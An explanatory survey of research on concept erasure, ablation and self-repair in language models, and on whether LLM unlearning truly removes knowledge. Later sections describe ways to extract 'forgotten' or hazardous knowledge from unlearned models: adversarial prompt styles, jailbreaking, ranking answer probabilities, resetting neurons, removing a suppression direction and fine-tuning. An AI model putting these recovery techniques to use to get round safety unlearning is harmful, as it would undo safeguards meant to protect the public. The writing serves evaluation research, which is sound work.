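Akbari and colleagues blame the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the representation are related. But if the test data had the same skew, part of the lost accuracy would be unavoidable for any eraser. In the last row, 80% of the African-American English tweets are happy, and only 20% of the others. A classifier whose predictions are independent of race has to predict "happy" equally often in both groups. If it predicts "happy" half of the time, it must mislabel at least 30% of each group, and no other rate gives a lower average error. So even a classifier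 that could detect sentiment perfectly would be right at most 70% of the time under this constraint.

Some of the damage depends on how the network arranges its information. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use LEACE to measure the interference between two concepts. They erase one and calculate how much less readable the other becomes:

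interference = 1 − (readability of the second concept after the erasure / its readability before).

A value of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the second concept has become unreadable. Reshaping representations so that the unwanted concept and the task shared less, then applying existing erasers, raised accuracy for the worst-served group by about 22 points on average. Leakage of the unwanted concept stayed about the same.

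### What a probe at chance rules out

If a well-trained probe stays at chance on a large set of new examples, then classifiers of the same kind, trained on the same amount of data, probably can't recover the attribute from that representation. The result doesn't cover other kinds of classifier, earlier layers, or an attacker who has more examples or knows the main-task label. It also can't show that a fact has been removed from a language model, since the three nonlinear erasers edit representations and leave the original model's weights unchanged.

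Researchers can make the result more convincing by reporting the highest accuracy from several probes, as Akbari and colleagues did with ten probes of two kinds. They also checked whether a network with five hidden layers could fit its *training* examples after the erasure. Such a network can often memorise examples even when there is no pattern to learn, but its training accuracy fell to nearly chance. This suggests that the erasure had mixed the two groups thoroughly, at least at the level of detail this network could detect.

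Simai and colleagues also tried other kinds of probe on their erased representations. In the mention-prediction dataset, where chance was about 50%, a neural network identified race 52.9% of the time, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a simple method that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours 57.3%.

They also tested for independence directly, without training a probe. They calculated HSIC between the erased representation and race, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how large it would be by chance. The test detected a dependence in 0 of 20 attempts with samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of 20 with 2,000 tweets, and 13 of 20 with 5,000 tweets. Chance alone would produce about one detection in 20. So the erased representation still depended on race, but too weakly for the test to detect in the small samples.

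## Switching off parts of a network and watching others take over

A probe shows what information can be read from a layer, but the network may not use that information. To find out what a network uses, researchers perform *ablation*: they switch off one of its components while it runs and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the component may have been irrelevant, or another part of the network may have taken over its role. In language models the second explanation is often at least partly right, because of how these models combine their components' outputs.

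### A shared running total

Most language models are *transformers*. For each token, a transformer keeps a running total, which is a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result to it. Most of these additions come from two kinds of component. An *attention head* brings in information from other tokens. A *neuron* computes a single number from the total, multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by that number, and adds the product to the total. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and turns it into a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

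For a fixed rescaling, and apart from a constant, a token's logit is a plain sum:

logit = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ,

where Cᵢ is the list that component i added and w is a list of weights for that token. The term w·Cᵢ is the component's *direct effect* on the token.

Suppose three heads add 2, 1.5 and 1 to the logit of the right answer, and the nearest rival has a logit of 1. Switching off the strongest head lowers the right answer's logit from 4.5 to 2.5, which is still the highest. The answer survives because the heads' contributions are added together, rather than forming a chain of steps in which one break would stop everything. The remaining contributions may also change, because later components take the total as input and can add something different when part of it is missing.

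Researchers who switch off a head have to choose what replaces its output. Later components may rely on the head's usual output level, so setting the output to zero can disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task. Many researchers therefore substitute the head's average output, or its output on unrelated text.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The researchers traced most of this difference to three "name mover" heads in the later layers, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

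They then switched off all three at once, and the right name's lead shrank by only 5%. In odds, that is a drop from about 35 to 1 to about 29 to 1. Other heads had started supplying the name. The researchers selected the eight with the most influence after the ablation and called them *backup name movers*. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers in the intact network. Two had copied both names equally, and the last two had mostly copied John, the wrong name, so nobody studying the intact network would have picked them as likely sources of the right one.

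Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the MLP layers, the layers made of neurons. The model could still do the task with any one of them switched off, except the first. Switching off all the later ones together made it fail. An engineer who tested these layers one at a time would therefore have wrongly concluded that the task needed only the first.

Even a careful search for the alternatives can miss some. Wang and colleagues listed 26 heads, including backups, that together reproduced 87% of the right name's lead. They checked the list by removing the same heads from it and from the whole network, then comparing the results. The results were similar when the heads were chosen at random. But when they searched for heads whose removal would make the results differ, they found a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead, so the list was still incomplete.

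### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that networks develop backups because of *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion weights trained without it.

The Hydra Effect describes experiments in which researchers gave a language model the beginnings of factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In the paper's worked examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the right answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one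 off, but the compensation here was only partial.

Across the collection of facts, switching off a layer usually reduced the network's support for the answer by less than the layer's direct effect. This is surprising because switching off a layer also removes input that later layers would have used, so one would expect the reduction to be larger.

But an answer can partly recover without a backup component taking over. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to lower the leading answer's logit, and that they lower it less when an earlier layer stops promoting that answer. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 1. Switching off the attention layer removes both effects, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. A third of the direct effect seems to have been restored, although no other component stores the fact. Partial recovery is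 therefore weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks. The evidence is stronger when researchers can identify the heads that now supply the answer, as in the name-mover experiment.

McGrath and colleagues also leave open whether the compensating layer restores only the missing layer's boost to the final answer, or also the intermediate information that the missing layer would have passed on.

### How much comes back

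Both experiments used narrow tasks, and the second removed a whole layer at a time. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, switched off single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. For the model Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of its own training data. They define *self-repair* as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

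If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and switching it off lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of what the head contributed.

The results for each head are averages over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of several families of models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, so removing a head still did some damage. The amount of self-repair varied from head to head and, for the same head, from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, and the prediction got better without the head. For other heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect was not clearly related to the damage from removing the head.

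Part of this repair comes from arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a number S that is proportional to the total's overall size. A head that promotes the right answer usually points the same way as much of the rest of the total, so removing it makes the total smaller. S then falls to a smaller value S′, which magnifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

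Suppose the right token had a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The rescaling makes up nearly 40% of the loss, although no component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured. It also explains why even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, though there was no later component to take over from them.

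The rest comes from components that do respond, including small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components wrote. Rushing and Nanda discuss a speculative reason for this. If each layer improves the current best guess, it will add more when that guess is weaker than usual, whether or not training rewarded it for acting as a backup.

### Facts spread over many neurons

The heads in these experiments mostly move information around, so an engineer who wants to remove a stored fact might instead look for the neurons that supply it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, researchers had to remove between 44 and 273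 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

Although 273 neurons is a lot for one fact, it is a small share of a network. It would be 0.06% of the roughly 460,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the study.

Having to switch off many neurons to change an answer doesn't by itself prove that the model has the fact in several places. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 3 logits and each relevant neuron contributes 0.03 to that lead. Changing the answer then takes 100 neurons, even if no two of them do the same thing. According to the press report, the right answer became gradually less probable as more neurons were switched off, which is consistent with many small contributions. But Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, which suggests some redundancy. They also found that the neurons involved mostly stood for concepts related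 to the fact, so a researcher can often tell what each one contributes.

The model's wrong answers can also show what it retains after losing a fact. 新智元 reports that when the researchers interfered with the neurons that help the model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another celebrated Latin American writer. The model had lost the name but kept enough to choose a plausible replacement. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would record this as complete forgetting.

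The remaining knowledge might come from other neurons, or the novel's title might be enough of a clue. Either way, the result is similar to a bank deleting a column of data when the other columns still narrow down its contents, except that the model's reconstruction was wrong. According to 新智元, the study suggests that language models could make some false statements in the same way, by substituting something that fits for a fact they lack.

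### What ablation leaves in the weights

Ablation switches off components of a network while it runs but leaves the weights unchanged, so the original answer returns as soon as researchers switch the components back on. If a model fails a question with certain components off, it was relying on them for that question, and the remaining components couldn't fully replace them during that run. The fact it needed is still in the weights.

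If a model can still name the right person without its three name movers, the information must have reached the output through other components. Ablation is good at revealing redundancy that a network can use immediately. It can miss redundancy that needs some adjustment first, such as a fact that other weights contain but that no component currently brings to the output when the question is worded this way.

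An engineer can make an ablation permanent by setting the chosen neurons' weights to zero, which is a form of *pruning*. The remaining weights may still be able to rebuild what those neurons did. Michelle Lo, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez tested this in their 2024 paper *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They pruned neurons that were important for a concept, retrained the models, and tracked where the concept reappeared. The models quickly regained their performance. Pruned concepts moved into neurons that already had similar meanings, and more advanced concepts moved to earlier layers.

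The quick return suggests that the surviving neurons gave the models a head start, but only a comparison with a control model could rule out learning from scratch. Either way, predictions based on which neurons mattered before pruning can fail after a little more training.

Unlearning methods change the weights too, but a change can keep the network from reaching an answer while leaving the knowledge in place. Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested appear to do this.

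### When removing one thing damages another

The neurons that took over pruned concepts then held both their old concepts and the new ones. Removing a shared neuron can therefore damage knowledge that was meant to stay. Redundancy creates the opposite problem, because knowledge spread across many components can survive when only some of them are removed.

The same applies to directions in the running total. A list of 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the theory of *superposition*, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap somewhat.

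When an engineer flattens one concept's direction, how much of a second concept's direction remains depends on how much the two overlap. Cosine similarity measures this overlap, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The second direction keeps √(1 − 0.1²), or 99.5%, of its length at a similarity of 0.1, but only √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, at 0.9.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage in unlearned models in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. They looked for pairs of entities, such as people, brands or medical terms, whose representations had a similarity of at least 0.9 in some layer, after correcting for the tendency of all representations in a language model to point roughly the same way. They then made the model unlearn one entity of each pair and asked it what the other entity was, what category it belonged to and what it was associated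 with. No unlearning request had named this second entity. Another language model marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

These are the falls in the average mark when the unlearning method simply raised the model's error on the named entities:

| Model and subject | Named for removal | Never named, similar representation | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, general facts | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA, medical terms | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
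| Qwen, general facts | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Qwen, medical terms | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Among medical terms, scores fell more for entities outside the removal request than for those named in it. The largest drop was for demographic groups on the LLaMA model, from 0.85 to 0.28.

Unlearning damages some other knowledge whichever entities are chosen, as the last column shows, so the damage from removing similar entities has to be compared with the damage from removing random ones. When Li and colleagues removed entities at random, entities never named in the requests lost 0.05 on average. When they removed the same number of entities with similar representations, the loss was 0.33. This is good evidence that overlap predicts the damage, though the test isn't quite clean, because the researchers matched the two sets of requests for size but not for how thoroughly the model forgot the named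 entities. The marks also measure only answers, so they can't show whether the damaged knowledge left the weights or became harder to express.

A test that checks only the forget set would miss all of this. Adding a retain set of unrelated material might not reveal it either, since the damage falls mainly on entities that overlap with the removed ones.

### How much do networks pack together?

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to superposition and argue that the entities need not be related in meaning. In autumn 2026, researchers disagreed about how common such arbitrary packing is. The older view, that it is common, rests on neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

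In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. He argues that many apparent mixtures of concepts are single concepts that grew in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In his account, a network short of neurons merges related concepts into broader ones rather than combining unrelated ones. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

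Other work from 2026 supports part of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as it does features extracted by a second, trained network. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They still describe some neurons as genuinely mixed.

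inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that this last figure comes from a single model. The post allows the same 2.9% increase in error and measures how many neurons each of 23 models has to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rises about twentyfold. Larger models are thus sparser in proportion, while each of their predictions involves more neurons.

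The weak activations are in different neurons for different tokens, so a neuron that is unnecessary for one sentence may be essential for the next. These sparsity figures therefore don't mean that an engineer could delete nine tenths of a network.

It would also be unsafe to delete a neuron just because it has a single job. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John". It contributes to answers about both John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the author of the fourth Gospel. An engineer who deleted it to remove knowledge of hacking tools would weaken the model's answer about the Bible. The deletion would probably not remove the hacking knowledge either, if the fact about John the Ripper depends on dozens of other neurons, as most of the tested facts did.

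## Questioning and inspecting language models that have been made to forget

Engineers usually make a language model forget something by training it further on the forget set, the examples of what it should lose, rather than by picking out neurons to delete. The training changes whichever weights improve a chosen score, the *objective*. In the three best-known methods, the objective depends on the model's answers or on the activations of one layer, and doesn't measure whether the weights still contain the information.

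### Three training objectives

*Gradient ascent* is the simplest. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the question x. Gradient ascent takes the same kind of step on the forget set, but uphill:

θ ← θ + η ∇(−log p(y|x)),

where θ stands for the weights and η sets the size of the step.

This loss has no upper limit, so training has no natural stopping point. The gradient on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it grows from 0.1 when p is 90% to 0.999 when p is 0.1%. Training therefore pushes hardest against answers the model has almost stopped giving, and other abilities suffer. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) prints replies from a model trained this way, which returned only blank space when asked questions such as which magazine a certain journalist works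 for. The blanks don't look like ignorance, because a model that had never learned the answer would probably have guessed.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and three colleagues proposed in 2024, weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let r be the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original. Training minimises

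L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β),

and the gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start, r and W are both 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. If each token in a 20-token answer has become 12 times less likely, then with β = 0.1, W has fallen to about 0.014 and training on that answer has almost stopped.

Gradient ascent and NPO both use objectives that depend only on the model's final output. Any change that makes the answer less likely improves the objective, even if it occurs just before the output and leaves everything earlier intact. Engineers usually add ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage to other knowledge.

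*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) acts on the activations of an early or middle layer. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The engineer picks a random direction u and a large number c, and trains a few layers to minimise

L = average over forget texts of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over retain texts of ‖h − h₀‖²,

where h is the layer's list of activations at a token, h₀ is the original model's list for the same token, and α sets the weight of the retain texts. Hazardous text should produce the same meaningless activations whatever it says, and the later layers then have nothing sensible to work with.

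If training met this goal perfectly at every token, the layer would carry no information about the content of the hazardous text. In practice, training only gets closer to the goal. If it moves every list 95% of the way to the target, the differences between two hazardous texts shrink to 5% of their former size. That may be enough to confuse the later layers, but anyone with access to the activations can multiply the remaining differences by 20 to restore them. The layers that training doesn't update may also still store many of the facts.

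### Invented authors and hazardous questions

Researchers test these methods mainly on two benchmarks. TOFU, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues released in 2024, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, 20 for each. Researchers first train a model on all of them and then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the model can't have learned about them from other data. Researchers can also produce the ideal comparison with little compute by training the same starting model on only the remaining authors.

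TOFU's main score, *Forget Quality*, uses this comparison. For each question, researchers calculate how much probability the model assigns to some wrong answers relative to a reworded version of the right one. They do the same for the comparison model and test whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. Forget Quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the distributions were the same. A value near 1 means the test found hardly any difference between the two sets.

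A score above 0.05, the usual cut-off, is weaker evidence than it sounds when the forget set is small. With the 40 questions that two authors supply, the score stays above 0.05 until the share of ratios below some value differs by about 30 percentage points between the two models. With 400 questions, a difference of about 10 points is enough to push the score below the cut-off.

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, 1,987 about cybersecurity and the rest about biology and chemistry. It also supplies texts to forget and texts to retain in biology and cybersecurity, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes. Researchers train a model on these texts and then give it the test, so a lower score shows that the effect has spread beyond the training examples. But the model learned the hazardous knowledge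 in its original training, and repeating that training without the hazardous material is far too expensive. Most researchers therefore have no model that was never trained on it to compare with, and they treat 25%, the score for guessing, as success.

*The WMDP Benchmark* argues that unlearning would keep a model on a company's own servers safe even if users jailbreak it (get around its refusals), because the model would lack the hazardous knowledge. For that to be true, unlearning must remove the knowledge, or at least suppress it well enough that determined questioners can't get it out.

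### Asking again

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested how well unlearning holds up. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on TOFU, then used NPO, RMU and two variants of NPO to make it forget two of TOFU's fictional authors. The variants were SimNPO, which simplifies the objective, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

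A second language model then put the 40 forgotten questions to each unlearned model in eight styles of adversarial prompt, and rewrote prompts that failed. A third model, the judge, compared each response with the correct answer and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1. Gupta and colleagues counted anything above 0.2 as a successful attack:

| Method | Forget Quality | Successful attacks, average | Range over the eight styles |
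|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |

SimNPO had an almost perfect Forget Quality, but the attacks extracted the information nearly as often as they did without unlearning. RMU's average is only 3.2 points below the last row, or about one question in 40. An attacker can try every style, so the average understates the risk. With NPO, one style alone succeeded on 87.5% of the questions.

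Clever prompting explains little of this gap, because the prompting style closest to a plain request succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Much of the gap must therefore come from the difference between Forget Quality, which compares the probabilities of prepared answers, and what the model writes when it generates its own answer.

The percentages probably overstate how much the models remembered, though. One of the researchers read ten responses without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a false answer as a leak. For example, it gave 0.739 to an unlearned model's response that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. In the third, the judge gave a correct answer 0.190, just below the threshold.

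Gupta and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and the number of words a response shared with the correct answer. This doesn't settle whether the high-scoring responses were correct, because a false answer in the form "his father was a … and his mother was a …" shares most of its words with the true one.

Some correct answers may be guesses. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model correctly gave the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as Kuwait City, which is what anyone would guess from the surname. A question can also contain most of its answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example in which researchers asked an NPO model how a childhood in Taipei had inspired a fictional author's work on sustainability. The model replied that growing up in Taipei had greatly influenced the author's writing on sustainability. Everything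 accurate in this reply is in the question, and the reply omits the detail that the model should have forgotten, which is the city's urbanisation and its effects on the environment.

Other leaks can't be guesses. For example, after NPO the model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's writing drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's knowledge of sociology. To separate leaks from guesses across the whole test, researchers would need to run the same attacks on a model that never trained on the two authors. Gupta and colleagues compare only with the model before unlearning, so their figures don't show how high such a model would score with this judge. The attacker also had help that a real one would lack, because a judge with access to the correct answer decided when to rewrite a prompt.

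The study also covers two methods that change only the prompt, not the weights. When the number of forgotten authors rose from two to twenty, Forget Quality fell from 0.266 to 0.001 for one method and from 0.405 to 0.006 for the other. Part of this fall may come from the larger sample, which makes the statistical test stricter.

### Questions in other languages

Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. The leak rate was highest in German, at 10%, followed by Spanish at 5%, French at 2.5% to 5%, and Chinese at 2.5%. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks.

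Unlearning in English is unlikely to have removed the facts more thoroughly in Japanese. The researchers measured these leaks by word overlap with a reference answer, not with the judge. If the reference was in English, even a perfect answer in Japanese would share almost no words with it. The model had also learned about the authors in English, so it may never have been able to answer in the other languages, and the paper gives no rate for the model before unlearning. In every language, the four methods had almost the same rate as each other, which suggests that the rate depended on the language or the measure rather than the unlearning. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing the 2.95% directly with the adversarial results.

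### Letting the model rank the answers

Questioning a model shows only what it writes, but researchers with access to the model itself can also see the probabilities of answers it doesn't give. In the second part of their neuron study, Shone and Dunlap concluded that most unlearning methods hide knowledge. They based this conclusion on publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity texts.

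The study scored 23 unlearned models in two ways, and the figures here come from a press report by 新智元. The usual way is to ask the model for the letter of the right option, and some models scored close to 25%. The other is to remove the letters and compare the probabilities the model gives to the wording of each option. Scored this second way, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

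To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to read four options, match one to its stored knowledge and output the corresponding letter. If unlearning breaks any of these steps, the score falls even if the model still stores the fact. Ranking the answers doesn't require the model to output a letter, so it can detect knowledge that the usual score misses.

But the count of 14 doesn't prove on its own that the knowledge survived. A model that has learned 20 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest would get about 20 of the other 80 right by luck, so half of its 40 correct answers would be lucky. If unlearning removed all 20 learned answers but left the model's guessing habits unchanged, such as a preference for familiar wording, the model could repeat its 20 lucky guesses and get 5 of the unlearned questions right by chance. It would then still put the right answer first on 25 of the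 40, or 63%. This is an extreme case, since unlearning is likely to disturb guesses too, but it shows why the ranking needs further evidence from inside the models.

### Two ways to lower a score

Inspecting the models' internals is more informative than questioning them. Shone and Dunlap found that the unlearning that generalised appears to work like a *backdoor*, a hidden reaction to a particular kind of input. In 新智元's account, text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal computation, but text on other subjects does not. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test belonged to this group.

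A disturbance of this kind could be as simple as adding the same list of numbers, v, to the running total that the layers share whenever a question is about cybersecurity. The totals for two such questions would still differ by exactly as much as before, so the information that distinguishes them would remain. The later layers would fail because v pushes their input outside the range they learned to handle. RMU trains the model to do something similar, by moving the totals for all hazardous text towards one point.

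In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or a method called TAR, the answer instead appeared to form partway through the layers and then be suppressed shortly before the output. Some neurons that were active on all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times more active with TAR. For example, if the right answer's logit reaches 6 by the middle of the network and the last few layers subtract 5, the model will give another answer even though it has completed nearly all the computation needed to find the right one.

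This is about what one would expect from objectives that penalise only the output. It may also help explain why unlearning damages other knowledge, though the neuron measurements alone don't establish that link. A neuron that is active on all text will affect unrelated subjects when it becomes 50 times stronger.

### Bringing the answers back

If a model has lost a fact, undoing a small part of what unlearning changed shouldn't restore it. 新智元 reports that researchers reset a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons in several unlearned models to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again.

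Resetting a neuron copies back some of the original model's weights, so in principle it could copy back part of a fact. But a few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain many facts, because most facts in the first part of the study depended on 44 or more neurons each.

Another experiment avoids this objection. In models made to forget with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, questions about cybersecurity shifted the internal activations in one common direction. When the researchers removed only that direction, the share of questions for which the models ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

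Removing a direction, which is also how concept erasure takes information away, cannot add facts about cybersecurity to a model, so the answers must have been recoverable from what the model still held. The new shares are also above the 63% that lucky guesses could produce in the earlier example, though that figure depends on the model's original score.

The result also affects the count of 14. A share of 32% to 47% is less than half, so if the two tests used the same questions, these models were among the nine that seemed to have forgotten most answers. In that case, at least some of the nine also still contained answers they didn't give.

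Researchers had already suspected that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used *activation patching*, which compares a model from before unlearning with a copy from after. The researcher gives both the same question, replaces the activations of one component in the unlearned copy with those from the original, and checks whether the right answer comes back. If it does, the unlearned model's other components can still use those activations to produce the answer.

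Patching in activations from a late layer of the original model may supply the answer itself, in which case getting the answer back doesn't show whether the unlearned model still has the knowledge. Activations from an early layer, where the original model has not yet retrieved the fact, give much better evidence. Hong and colleagues also restored some of the original weights. They concluded that unlearning had changed how the models retrieve knowledge without erasing it from the weights, and that it inevitably affected unrelated knowledge too. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Hong co-wrote, therefore tries to find the features that encode a concept and edit them directly in the weights.

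### A network whose knowledge is readable

All of these experiments infer what a model's weights contain from what happens after some change, because nobody can read a fact directly from billions of weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a two-layer network small enough for researchers to read facts directly from its weights. The method sorts the weights into positive and negative and looks for patterns in the signs.

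A made-up network shows what such a reading can reveal. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1, and it should output 1 if a and b are both 1, or if c and d are. (The two pairs never occur together.) Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = max(0, a + b − 1), h₂ = max(0, c + d − 1), output = h₁ + h₂.

Training could make the network forget the rule about a and b by setting the weight between h₁ and the output to zero. The network would then output 0 when a and b are both 1, and someone who saw only its outputs couldn't distinguish it from a network that had never learned the rule. But h₁ would still compute whether a and b are both 1, and its incoming weights would still encode the rule, so changing one weight would bring the behaviour back. If training instead changed the incoming weights of h₁ until it no longer responded to the pair, the rule would be gone from the network.

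The ICLR study applies standard unlearning methods to its network and checks which of these two things they do. It also tests how easily different kinds of further training bring back a supposedly erased concept. It found that knowledge can persist after unlearning and resurface later. A two-layer network can't show how often this happens in large language models, which store facts across many layers. But researchers can see the knowledge in it directly, so they don't have to infer it from a probe or a patch.

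### Models that may have lost the knowledge

Shone and Dunlap's conclusion covers only most of the methods they tested, so some may have removed knowledge. The nine models that no longer ranked most of the right answers first are the obvious candidates, but 新智元 doesn't identify them, and the K-FADE and CUT results show that a low rank isn't enough evidence of removal.

None of the four methods in the TOFU attacks seems to have removed most of the facts, but individual facts may have gone. Asked about a forgotten novelist, the RMU model twice described him as an author of books on the programming language C#, once when the question was about his books and once when it was about his genre. A consistent invention fits a model that has lost the fact and filled the gap. It would also fit one in which something still blocks the right answer. (The judge gave these two responses 0.189 and 0.213,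 so one false answer counted as forgetting and the other as a leak.)

Newer methods score better on TOFU. *BLADE* (2026) found that only two of the methods it compared, its own and one called PDU, consistently reduced the probability of the forgotten answers to 0.01 or less while preserving other abilities. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers paraphrased or altered the questions. However, this probability measures only the model's output, and suppression in the last few layers could also make it very low without removing the knowledge.

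Severely damaging a model can also remove knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes three unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had collapsed so completely that further training restored at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Those models may well have lost that knowledge, along with much else, but they are no use to a developer who wants a working model.

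### When outsiders can only ask questions

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could reply that hidden knowledge is harmless. Its customers can't reset neurons or remove directions, so suppression may look the same to them as removal. A disturbance triggered by the topic works especially well here, because it is hard to ask about an attack on a computer system without mentioning anything related to computer security. A 2026 position paper likewise argues that developers should focus on controlling risky outputs.

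The reply is sound only if the suppression withstands questioning. The TOFU attacks used just questions and succeeded on most of the forgotten material, even with a generous allowance for the judge's mistakes. They targeted harmless facts about two invented people in a small model, so they don't show how well the best cybersecurity unlearning would resist similar questions. But given their success, a good Forget Quality score is no reason to assume that it would resist them.

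Some services also let customers see the probabilities of the model's words or fine-tune the model. With the probabilities, a customer can rank candidate answers as the researchers did. Ranking helps little with open-ended questions, but many security questions have only a few possible answers, such as which version of a program has a certain flaw. *The WMDP Benchmark* lists harmful fine-tuning through a company's own service among the threats that unlearning should stop. In 2024 Deeb and Roger restored unlearned models to 88% of their former accuracy by fine-tuning them on other facts of the same kind.

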